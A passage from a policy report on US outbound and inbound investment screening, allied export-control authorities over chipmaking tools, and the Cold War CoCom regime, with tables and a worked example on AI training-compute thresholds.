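Congress could combine IEEPA's reach with a more durable commitment. Casey and colleagues note that Congress has often directed presidents to use IEEPA's powers for particular sanctions. It could likewise pass a law that bans American servicing of advanced Chinese chip factories, waives the need for a declared emergency, and suspends parts of the ban if partners fail to match it. A president could still enforce such a law weakly, but could not repeal it by ending an emergency.

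## Investment screening at home and abroad

Investors can give a foreign company help that no export license covers. An American venture fund that buys part of a Shanghai chip startup may send it no designs or software but still help the founders recruit engineers, find customers and raise money. Mondaq's *Treasury's New Outbound Investment Security Program Rule* quotes Treasury's term for such help, the "intangible benefits" of investment. Foreign investment in American companies can also transfer knowledge that control lists don't fully cover. For example, a foreign investor on an American company's board can learn which designs failed and why.

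US law now covers investment in both directions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in the country, and the Treasury restricts American investment in China. CFIUS gives easier treatment to some countries that run their own screening, but the 2025 statute on outbound investment has no similar provision.

### The bargain of 2018

As introduced, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) would have had the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) review not only foreign investment at home but also overseas joint ventures in which American critical-technology companies shared intellectual property and support. According to Akin Gump, a consensus against this idea formed over many congressional hearings. The committee would have had to review many harmless ventures. It would also have missed the same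 technology whenever an American company sold it, because a sale is not an investment.

Congress dropped the outbound power and instead wrote section 1758 into ECRA, which requires Commerce to identify and control emerging technologies regardless of how a deal is structured. ECRA and FIRRMA, the CFIUS reform law, both passed in August 2018. They remain connected because officials choosing technologies under section 1758 must consider what CFIUS has learned from its cases.

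The objection about ordinary sales was sound, but section 1758 deals only with technology, so BIS has nothing to license when a fund contributes money, contacts and management advice. BIS was also slow to start using section 1758, which left the technology half of the problem largely unaddressed for several years. Some members of Congress had been concerned about American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, and they kept proposing new measures.

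### How CFIUS uses export control lists

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, a group of federal agencies that can negotiate conditions on a foreign investment. The president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. Before 2018, CFIUS could generally review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. The statute, published on GovInfo as *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not anyone uses it.

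FIRRMA extended CFIUS review to minority investments in American companies that work with critical technologies, if the investment brings a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. The law takes most of its definition of "critical technologies" from the export control lists, including anything that Commerce controls under section 1758.

Since October 2020, the duty to notify CFIUS in advance has also depended on export licensing. Suppose a Chinese company and a Japanese company each want to buy 30% of an American maker of etching tools and take a board seat. If the toolmaker's technology needs an export license for China but not for Japan, the Chinese company's investment must be filed with CFIUS. The Japanese company's generally need not be, unless a foreign government has a large stake in the Japanese company.

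When BIS adds an item agreed with allies to its control list, American investment screening usually tightens too, without another vote in Congress. But an error in the list affects both export controls and investment screening. A technology that BIS has overlooked may not trigger a mandatory filing, although CFIUS can still review a deal that gives a foreigner control.

FIRRMA also allows CFIUS to share confidential information with allied governments about deals when national security requires it. If a Chinese buyer fails to acquire an American company and then approaches a similar one in Germany, US officials can warn the German government. Congress also said that the president should "urge and help allies" to set up similar screening, according to the text reproduced by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. This statement does not bind the president.

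### The reward for excepted foreign states

CFIUS's regulations give allies a more concrete reason to act. They let qualifying investors from "excepted foreign states" skip the mandatory filings. CFIUS also cannot review those investors' minority stakes, though it can still review deals that give them control. The regulations also set conditions on a company's owners and directors, so registering in an excepted country is not enough to qualify.

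In 2020 Treasury named Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, citing their close intelligence and defense-industrial ties with the United States. It added New Zealand in 2022. To keep the status, a country had to run a robust process for screening foreign investments and coordinate with Washington on investment security. Treasury gave the first three countries until February 2023 to meet these requirements, and by then it had found that all four met them.

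Several of these countries changed their laws in those years. Australia introduced a stricter national security test in January 2021, New Zealand strengthened its screening in 2020 and 2021, and Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022. The American offer probably gave officials an extra argument and a deadline, but it does not fully explain the changes. British ministers had begun consulting on new powers in October 2017, ten months before FIRRMA passed, and Australia and New Zealand acted partly because they feared that foreign investors would buy companies weakened by the pandemic.

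It also went to four countries that were already close intelligence partners and supply few of the inputs to advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were not among them. Offering them a published route to the same status might have had more influence on chip policy.

Treasury has since considered a benefit for individual investors. In February 2026 it asked for comments on how such a program should work, in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). A trusted Dutch or Japanese company could benefit even if its government did not qualify as an excepted state, so that government would have one less reason to change its own law.

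### From the 2023 order to the 2025 statute

According to CSIS, policymakers returned to outbound investment after reports that American firms were investing in Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. The listing restricted exports to these companies but often did not stop American funds from buying their shares. In August 2023, President Biden issued an order under IEEPA that declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies.

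The resulting rule, the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them. Foreign Investment Watch's *Outbound Rule Released; Experts Say Regime Could Also Impact U.S. Companies* (2024) cites a former Treasury official who called this list of technologies "markedly shorter" than the White House's list of 19 critical technologies.

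Under the US outbound investment program, investors must work out whether a company is covered. Treasury publishes no list of covered companies, and unlike CFIUS, the program does not review each deal in advance. Investors are responsible for what they knew and what they could have learned through a reasonable and diligent inquiry, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Creating U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024).

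The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) gave the program a statutory basis in December 2025, as part of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Its main operative text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), applies to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Treasury's draft rules leave out Venezuela because Maduro is no longer in power, according to Torys' *Retooled US Outbound Investment Rules Under The COINS Act* (2026). Torys expects the addition of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to have little effect because sanctions already prevent most American business with them.

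The Act covers semiconductors and microelectronics, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. Treasury can add other sectors. Covered deals include buying shares, making loans that carry ownership-like rights, building a plant in China and forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world. An American's investment in a foreign fund may also be covered if the fund is likely to invest in such companies.

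A company outside China can count as Chinese if Chinese entities together own at least half of it. The Act exempts publicly traded securities, ordinary bank lending, and buyouts of Chinese owners' interests in businesses outside the listed countries. It also lets Treasury exempt small deals and any category of deal it considers to be in the national interest.

Unlike ECRA's control on US persons, the COINS Act directly covers foreign companies that Americans control. A Singaporean subsidiary of an American toolmaker therefore cannot make a banned investment on its parent's behalf. Congress could take the same approach if it wrote a new control on servicing chip factories.

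But the Act leaves a gap much like the one Congress worried about in 2018. An American who advises a Chinese AI company's founders for a salary has not made an investment, even if an American shareholder would give them the same advice. BIS's control on US persons covers work on advanced chip production in China but does not generally cover management advice to an AI startup.

### Treasury's draft rules

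Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final rules. It released a draft on 22 October 2026, with comments due on 7 December. The 2025 rule applies until the new one takes effect. Investors submitted about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

The biggest proposed change concerns AI. Under the current rule, the treatment of an AI company depends on what its system is for and how much computing was used to train it. Treasury would replace these tests with a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system". Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) explains that the definition would extend beyond powerful models to software, robots and autonomous vehicles that run on AI models, and would cover most companies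 that "enhance or extend" another developer's model.

Treasury also proposes to ban investments in Chinese makers of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before EUV. The ban would complement export controls on tools, because American investors could otherwise finance Chinese companies trying to replace ASML's products.

The draft adds biotechnology, including many drugs and vaccines, to the sectors that Congress named. It would also turn some reportable investments into banned ones if the company receiving the investment is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Publicly traded shares would remain exempt, so K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that the new bans would most affect private companies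 and investments that carry governance rights.

### One investment under both sets of rules

Suppose a California venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 10% of a private AI company in Shanghai. The company has trained a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^23 operations.

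The rule in force requires notification of an investment if the company's general-purpose model was trained with more than 10^23 operations, and bans the investment above 10^25. The fund can therefore invest and report the deal afterwards. If the company had trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the fund could not invest. Treasury's draft would ban both deals.

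| What the fund wants to buy | Rule in force | Treasury's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the company with the smaller model | Allowed, with notice | Banned |
| 10% of the company with the larger model | Banned | Banned |
| 10% of a company that extends another developer's model | Often allowed | Usually banned |
| A small passive stake in a listed AI company | Allowed | Allowed |

If the fund broke the ban, the maximum civil penalty would be $40 million, twice the value of the deal. Treasury could also make the fund sell its shares. The draft keeps IEEPA's maximum penalty, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Treasury's first penalty under the program involved a much smaller investment. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that the penalty was $200,000, for failing to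 report an AI investment of about $92,000.

A German fund could buy the same 10% without breaking American law, as long as no American directed the deal. If an American partner at the German fund approved it, that partner could be liable. An American pension fund that invested in the German fund might also need a binding promise that its money would not go into such deals. These provisions make it harder for Americans to invest through foreigners but do not stop the German fund from using German money.

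### What allies screen

Most allied governments screen foreign investment coming in, and far fewer screen what their own companies invest abroad.

| Government | Foreign investment coming in | Domestic money going abroad |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Member states decide; negotiators agreed in December 2025 to make screening compulsory in all of them | Commission asked member states in January 2025 to review deals in chips, AI and quantum technology |
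| United Kingdom | Buyers must report many acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors | No separate program, though the inbound law can cover some deals involving British technology |
| Japan | Foreigners need clearance for stakes as small as 1% in some listed companies | Prior notice in a few sectors such as weapons, with no general program for chips or AI |
| South Korea | Government reviews foreign purchases of companies that hold "national core technology" | Companies need approval, or must give notice, to transfer that technology abroad |
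| Taiwan | Chinese investors need approval | Companies need approval to invest in China |

In January 2025, the European Commission recommended that member states review deals made since 2021 and report their findings by the end of June 2026. The recommendation did not ban any deals. This is a slow start, but many European governments had never collected this information, and a sensible restriction would be hard to design without it.

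Britain and Japan mostly adjusted their rules on inbound investment. In July 2025, the British government proposed giving semiconductors their own category in its list of sensitive sectors. In May 2025, Japan narrowed its exemptions for investors whose home governments can compel them to hand over information.

South Korea's approach is closer to the American one of 2018. It regulates technology rather than capital, so a Korean chipmaker may need permission to equip a plant in China with certain processes, but not to buy shares in a Chinese company. In July 2025, the government increased the penalties for leaking protected technology.

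Taiwan has the strictest outbound system of the five and has had one for decades. It reviews its companies' investments in China and restricts the chip technology they may take there. In 2025 its legislature also gave the government more power to stop large investments in other countries. Taiwan's rules developed from its particular relationship with Beijing, so other governments would find them hard to copy. But they are good evidence that an economy dependent on chip sales can tolerate outbound controls.

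### How much the statute helps a joint regime

Other governments could copy much of the COINS Act because it restricts a country's own citizens, companies and subsidiaries and does not depend on claims over foreign-made goods. A Dutch version could stop Dutch investors from funding Chinese lithography companies without relying on American jurisdiction. The Act also lets Treasury share confidential filings with allied governments for national security purposes, so partners could compare the deals they see.

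But its duties to work with allies are weak. Treasury "should" encourage partners to develop similar programs, write a strategy for doing so and consider offering technical help. It must send Congress an annual report on any strategy, listing the countries to approach and the obstacles. These deadlines appear to run from when the new rules are issued, although the drafting is garbled. If Treasury finishes the rules in March 2027, the first report might not be due until March 2028.

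The statute is also temporary. CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* reproduces a clause that ends the Act seven years after its enactment, on 18 December 2032, so rules issued in March 2027 would have less than six years to run. An ally would have to pass its own law before the Act expired for the two to overlap, and then trust a later Congress to renew the Act.

Within that period, the Act requires Treasury to collect notifications but lets it choose whether to ban investments. A later secretary could lift every ban and still comply, but would have to go through public notice and comment, and people harmed by the decision could challenge it in court. Neither constraint applies when BIS changes most export controls under ECRA. These constraints make an outbound ban harder to drop in a trade deal, but also slower to change when an ally wants different terms.

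Opponents of outbound investment screening argue that sanctions and export controls can already address the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Supporters reply that new measures are needed to counter Chinese policies that encourage or require American companies to hand over technology. The supporters have the better argument about venture investors, because no control list covers their contacts and advice. The opponents are mostly right when a joint venture transfers controlled technology, since the American partner already needs an export license.

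A harder problem is that money is much easier to replace than an ASML machine. If the California fund withdraws, the Shanghai company can look for capital from a German fund, a Gulf investor or a Chinese city government. It might lose American contacts and perhaps some credibility with customers, but nobody has measured how much these losses slow a company down. If Germany joined the restrictions, the company could still look for money from many other sources.

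The program's effect is hard to judge from the available figures. Treasury's 100 notifications cover completed or planned deals and do not show how many investors stayed away. American venture investment in China had also fallen steeply before January 2025, because of political tension, Chinese regulation and a weaker Chinese economy. In *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Skadden did not expect the COINS Act to greatly affect outbound investment flows, but it was writing before Treasury proposed the flat ban on AI, which could affect more deals.

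The flat ban might also make agreement with allies harder. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure as the present limit, 10^25 operations, to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A European government could adopt that limit for investments without accepting that every Chinese AI application is a security threat. The proposed biotechnology ban raises a similar difficulty, because European drug companies have many Chinese partners and European governments may not see a vaccine venture as a military matter.

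*Treasury Issues Draft Regulations for Outbound Investment Security Program* describes a reward for partners in Treasury's 2024 proposal, which was an exception for deals "with or involving" people from countries whose outbound investment policies adequately addressed American security concerns. The final rule kept a version of this exception. The COINS Act does not mention one, but Treasury could probably create it through its power to exempt deals in the national interest.

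Such an exception would let an American fund join, for example, a Japanese-led investment in China that the Japanese government had already reviewed. Japanese funds would find it easier to raise American money, but the benefit would be small. Most allied investors need no American permission to invest in China now, so the United States has much less to offer them than it had to offer ASML.

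## What allied governments can do under their own laws

An American statute cannot give an allied government powers it lacks under its own law. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Taiwan can already control chips and chipmaking tools that no multilateral regime has listed, and South Korea can do so together with other countries. Most of these governments have much weaker powers over named buyers, commercial uses such as advanced chipmaking, and the work of engineers.

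### Four powers in six legal systems

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, compared the export control laws of five chip-supplying allies and the EU with American law. They concluded that a lack of legal authority alone could not explain why allies had not matched the American controls. Several governments have changed their rules since the study was published in March 2025, and the table includes the main changes.

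| Government | Lists beyond the regimes | Lists of restricted buyers | End-use rules for unlisted items | Control of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, since 2025, for items that all member states agree to control | None, except through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, by regulation | None | As in EU law | As in EU law |
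| Germany | Yes, by ordinance | None | As in EU law | As in EU law |
| Japan | Yes, by government order | Foreign organizations linked to weapons programs | Weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Yes, since 2024, with cooperating countries | Names under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of chipmaking tools for China | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC | Weapons of mass destruction | None in its export law, though other laws restrict engineers |

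### National lists inside the EU

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, contains a common control list that binds every member state. Article 9 lets a member state ban or require a license for exports of dual-use items not on the list, for reasons of public security or human rights. That state must notify the Commission and the other member states and give its precise reasons.

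This limits the arguments a minister can use. A minister can present keeping advanced tools away from weapons designers as a matter of public security, but preserving an American lead in AI is much harder to present that way. Washington therefore helps allied officials most when it shares evidence of military use. Allen and Goldston describe reports that the first Trump administration showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence in 2019, before the Netherlands limited exports of EUV machines. In October 2020 the Dutch defense ministry concluded in an internal memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to face advanced weapons.

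The Netherlands cited Article 9 in June 2023, when it issued its Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors. It needed no new statute, because its Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 already provided for such controls. In September 2024 it added two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had been controlling on its own. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report drawing on Reuters, Dutch MPs had asked what the American control meant for Dutch sovereignty. The new Dutch rules copied the American wording on lithography.

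Germany used its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance in the same way in July 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) reproduces the German list, which covers etching tools that can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon. The list also covers the know-how for making "gate-all-around" transistors, which the newest advanced chips use. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany made the 2024 additions to align with American controls.

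The same officials said that restrictions aimed at one country have to go through sanctions, and a Dutch minister has called Dutch policy "country-neutral", but the legal texts are more flexible. Article 3 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows license requirements for unlisted items going to "all or certain destinations". Germany's list requires a license for some metal-coating equipment only if the buyer or destination is Iran, and its chip entries exempt shipments to close partners such as Japan and the United States. Iran was already under sanctions, so the Iran entry is a weak political precedent for naming a major trading partner. Still, the legal texts suggest that Germany and the Netherlands are choosing not to name China.

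A national list does not automatically bind the rest of the EU. Suppose an Austrian company makes an etching tool that Germany lists and Austria does not. Under Article 10, the company can ship the tool to China without an Austrian license unless Austrian officials tell it that the tool may be intended for a use that threatens public security. However, Article 11 lets Germany require a license for a German-made tool sent to Austria if the company or the authorities know that its final destination is outside the EU, provided nobody will process it in Austria first.

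Article 10 became usable on 20 October 2023, when the Commission published its first compilation of national lists (University of Liège, 2023). That compilation contained only the Dutch and Spanish lists (VATupdate, *The European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists*, 2023). By May 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had reported measures under Article 9 to the Commission. Fewer have working controls, because some of these measures, such as Bulgaria's, only allow the government to impose controls later.

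### A common list without Russia's consent

In early 2024 the European Commission thought that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls on items that the multilateral export control regimes had not agreed to control. But in September 2025 it adopted some such controls without needing an amendment to the Dual-Use Regulation.

The Commission relied on the commitments that the member states had confirmed in May 2025. The Regulation's preamble ties changes in the common list to commitments that governments have accepted by treaty or as members of the regimes. According to the European Commission (2025), the member states said they had made theirs "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Wassenaar itself had not agreed these commitments, so this was a generous reading of the preamble. It is useful for a joint regime because it lets a commitment among willing suppliers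 become binding law across the EU.

The member states accepted a second set of commitments in April 2026, which led to the list that took effect in November. Besides the new chip thresholds, the list includes controls on tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium in layers one atom thick, on equipment for coating wafers and inspecting masks for EUV lithography, and on two types of wafer-cleaning tool, according to the National Law Review. Japanese and American companies are the main suppliers of some of these tools, so the common list can support a joint control even where Europe is not the leading producer.

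The method has limits. All 27 governments accepted the commitments, so one reluctant government could probably keep an item off the common list. National authorities also decide on licenses, and Allen and Goldston point out that a government can approve every application it receives. The EU gave the Commission power to amend the list for only five years from September 2021, and in July the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for another five.

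The Commission is also reviewing the Regulation itself. It set a deadline of 15 October 2026 for public comments on whether the law remained fit for purpose, and said that new security threats might require changes, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The review is an evaluation rather than a proposal for a new law, but a government that wanted EU controls on named buyers or services could use it to ask for them.

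### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers technology in Article 25 and goods in Article 48. Japan can act without a regime's agreement if an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". The government cited this power in March 2023 when it announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking tools. In September 2024 it added certain electron microscopes and gate-all-around technology, and in January 2025 it proposed 21 more items.

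Japan and the Netherlands both used existing statutes in 2023 to control goods that Wassenaar had not listed. CSIS's 2026 commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems* is therefore wrong about goods when it claims that neither country can control unlisted items. Its warning that binding commitments to a new regime could require slow work in both legislatures is more persuasive.

Japan has also widened its rules on buyers and uses. In January 2025 the trade ministry added 42 organizations to its list of foreign buyers of concern. In October 2025 it extended its "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted goods, so exporters must now check more of those goods for possible use in making conventional weapons. These rules still require a link to weapons, so they would not normally cover a Chinese factory that makes phone processors, however advanced its chips.

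South Korea's Foreign Trade Act used to allow controls only on items that the four international regimes had agreed to control. In August 2024 the legislature added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". South Korea can now join a plurilateral control but apparently cannot create a control on its own. An unpublished understanding like the one of January 2023 might therefore be a poor legal basis for South Korean controls, because officials may need an arrangement they can cite. As of March 2025, South Korea had not used the new power on advanced chip technology.

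South Korea has used another law, its industrial technology act, more freely. The American chip industry association told the US government that South Korea had often relied on the act to stop transfers to China, even those with no direct link to weapons. The act covers 76 technologies that the South Korean government considers vital to the economy.

Taiwan controls exports under Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act. It treats China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, an openly China-specific control of the kind the other governments avoid. It also added Huawei and SMIC to its own entity list in June 2025. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had found that no ally publicly restricted Chinese chip companies in this way.

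Taiwan's export law does not cover services, but its National Security Act protects technology for making chips at 14 nanometers and below, and people who work on such technology need approval to travel to China. A 2024 study by DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, found that remote work offers a way around such rules. Engineers working remotely from Taiwan for the Chinese company Bitmain helped it design advanced AI chips without having to move to China, and TSMC then made the chips.

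### Restricting buyers and engineers

The lack of an EU buyer list matters less for listed goods than for unlisted ones. If ASML needs a license for a machine, Dutch officials can refuse every application to sell it to SMIC. The EU would have to use sanctions to stop all sales to SMIC of pumps, older tools and other equipment that no control list covers, and sanctions need the agreement of every member state.

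Services are harder to control. The Dual-Use Regulation defines "technical assistance" broadly enough to include repairs, maintenance, training and advice by telephone, so a Dutch engineer who flies to Shanghai to fix a lithography machine is clearly providing it. But Article 8 requires a license only if the equipment may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts of illegally exported arms.

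It is doubtful that the military rule covers China. The Regulation counts embargoes that EU governments adopted through a Council decision or common position, along with those of the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 declaration by European leaders.

Allen and Goldston think that allies could restrict engineers under existing law by adopting BIS's theory that help with advanced chip production may support weapons of mass destruction. Allied officials told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine, governments used existing powers to impose restrictions they had thought would need new statutes. The EU's common list is another example of a legal obstacle that governments overcame once they wanted to.

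The EU Regulation, however, is poorly suited to restricting maintenance. Article 8 exempts the minimum help needed to install, operate, maintain or repair equipment that a government has licensed for export. If the Netherlands licensed a machine for export in 2024, it could not easily use this article to stop basic maintenance in 2027. The Regulation's preamble also treats cross-border technical assistance as an EU responsibility, so the Dutch parliament probably could not restrict this maintenance on its own.

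The rule also applies to people and companies resident or established in a member state, whereas the American control covers US citizens anywhere. A Dutch citizen living in Shanghai would probably fall outside the EU rule, as would a Chinese engineer at ASML's local subsidiary. A new law would have to cover foreign subsidiaries to stop a toolmaker from using local staff.

Some governments have chosen not to restrict maintenance even where they could. Germany's controls on gate-all-around technology exclude know-how for maintaining tools. By May 2026, Germany and France had also told the Commission that they had not used an option to extend Article 8 to unlisted equipment.

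Spare parts offer a partial solution because they are goods, so a government can put them on its control list. An engineer can do little for a broken machine without them. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines. Controlling parts alone would probably work more slowly, since factories could use up their stocks first.

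### What the delay in 2023 cost

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, two months after reaching the understanding with Washington. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the interval to buy chipmaking tools. China imported $5 billion of them in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to Financial Times figures that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

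Chinese chipmakers were also expanding, so stockpiling explains only part of the 72% increase. But buyers had several months' notice that some machines might become unavailable. Neither government needed a new statute to act, and many of the same allies had imposed controls on Russia within days in 2022, so politics and administrative procedure explain the 2023 delay better than a lack of legal power does.

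The arrangement was also narrower than the American controls. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, told the Senate in February 2023 that it would not restrict named buyers or the work of Dutch and Japanese citizens. He said it also would not specifically control exports that help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking tools. Japan decided against a presumption of denial, so a license requirement there did not amount to a ban the way it often did in the United States.

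Sales to China help explain this caution. About half of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools went there in the first three quarters of 2024. In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss from sending optical parts for advanced chipmaking to China, and that the German government was reluctant. German law allows unilateral controls to protect essential security interests, so a lack of legal authority was probably not the main obstacle. The Dutch government, which opposes the MATCH Act, still prefers to decide each application separately.

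Administrative capacity is another constraint. The United States gave BIS $222.4 million in fiscal 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office the following year. But CSIS reports that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals and has sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments. Even willing allies need US counterparts to work out the technical details of a joint list of chipmaking tools.

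### When production moves abroad

In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners and required individual licenses for hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so it could not require licenses for the chemicals those subsidiaries made.

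Allen and Goldston therefore recommend that allies adopt such rules. The risk that companies will move production is real, though production of an EUV machine would be harder to move than production of a chemical because it depends on specialized suppliers. Copying the American rule would also create new disputes. A tool that used Dutch, Japanese and American technology could need three licenses for one sale, even when the three governments broadly agreed.

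A joint regime could leave each member with less need to claim authority over foreign-made goods by adding members and by licensing both the product and the means of making it. If a Japanese toolmaker moved production to Malaysia, Malaysia could join the control. If the company moved production into China itself, as the chemical makers moved into South Korea, adding members would not help. Japan would then have to control the know-how needed to build the tools there, which Article 25 allows. Germany's list already covers the technology for producing the etching tools it controls.

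### Which gaps need a new law

Allied governments could remove many of the differences in their export controls under their existing laws. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Taiwan could list the same tools and spare parts as the United States, refuse licenses for the same factories and put the rules into effect on the same day. South Korea could do much of this too, but a written arrangement would give it a firmer legal basis. EU governments could also agree on further additions to the EU's common list, as they did in 2025 and 2026.

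The EU would need to amend its Dual-Use Regulation to create a list of restricted Chinese chip companies, unless governments were willing to use sanctions. It would also need an amendment to set a clear rule against supplying unlisted goods for advanced chipmaking, because Article 4 covers only weapons and military uses. A member state might try to write such a restriction into its national list under Article 9, but a company could argue that the state was using a power to control items as a general power to control uses. Japan may have more freedom to act, because its trade law leaves much of the detail to government orders and refers broadly to international peace and security.

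A dependable ban on servicing Chinese chip factories would also need legislation in the EU, and probably in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Reinterpreting the weapons rules would be quicker and might be enough in a crisis. But allied companies would have good grounds to challenge the theory that maintaining a commercial chip factory supports weapons of mass destruction, and a later government could drop the new interpretation without a vote.

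New EU legislation could take years. The Commission began reviewing the previous Dual-Use Regulation in 2011, and its replacement became law in 2021, much weaker than the original draft. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days, which might be enough for the Netherlands to add a machine to its control list, but not for the EU to create a new power over engineers.

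## What Cold War statutes did to allied cooperation

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and a small group of allied supplier countries kept a common list of goods to withhold from named adversaries. Joint chip controls would need a similar regime. The United States used its laws to threaten to cut allies' aid, restrict their companies, offer easier licensing to countries outside the group and penalize violators. Penalties did the least diplomatic damage when a company had broken a rule that its own government accepted.

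### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. The members probably never put their agreement in writing, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. CoCom's decisions were not legally binding. Each government carried them out under its own law and punished its own exporters for violations.

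CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and every decision had to be unanimous. A government whose company wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the others for an exception, which any of them could block. A government could also override the group by citing its national interest, but members did this only about 12 times in 30 years.

The United States used its veto far more than any other CoCom member. In 1977, CoCom considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American exporters made 419 of the requests, and CoCom rejected none of theirs. American firms led in computers, the goods most often involved, so they had more reason to request exceptions. But many Europeans suspected that Washington was protecting its own companies' sales.

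### The Battle Act and the threat to end aid

The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act, tied American aid to export controls. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The act gave an American administrator 30 days to list the arms, nuclear materials, petroleum and other strategic goods to embargo. If a country receiving aid knowingly let a listed item go to the Soviet bloc more than 60 days after that, the United States had to end all military, economic and financial aid to that country on the administrator's recommendation.

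The president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security, but he had to explain the decision to Congress. He could not make this exception if the shipment contained arms or nuclear materials. The act also required the president to invite countries that received no aid to cooperate, but it offered them little beyond technical advice.

No president ever ended a country's aid under the Battle Act. The threat of a cutoff may have worked, or officials may have wanted to avoid a confrontation. The Office of Technology Assessment says the reason is unclear, but its account of CoCom's exceptions supports the second explanation. When CoCom approved a sale, the president could cite that approval to justify continuing aid. The lack of cutoffs therefore doesn't show that allies always complied, although the prospect of appearing in public reports to Congress may have deterred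 some sales.

Historical accounts give American aid much of the credit for CoCom's strict early list. In *The Return of Export Controls*, the trade economist Bown (2023) argues that allies who depended on the Marshall Plan accepted controls that mostly reflected American interests. The figures in the 1979 study suggest that the Korean War also mattered a great deal.

| Year | US aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
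|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 265 (March), 170 (August) |
| 1955 | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion | No figure |

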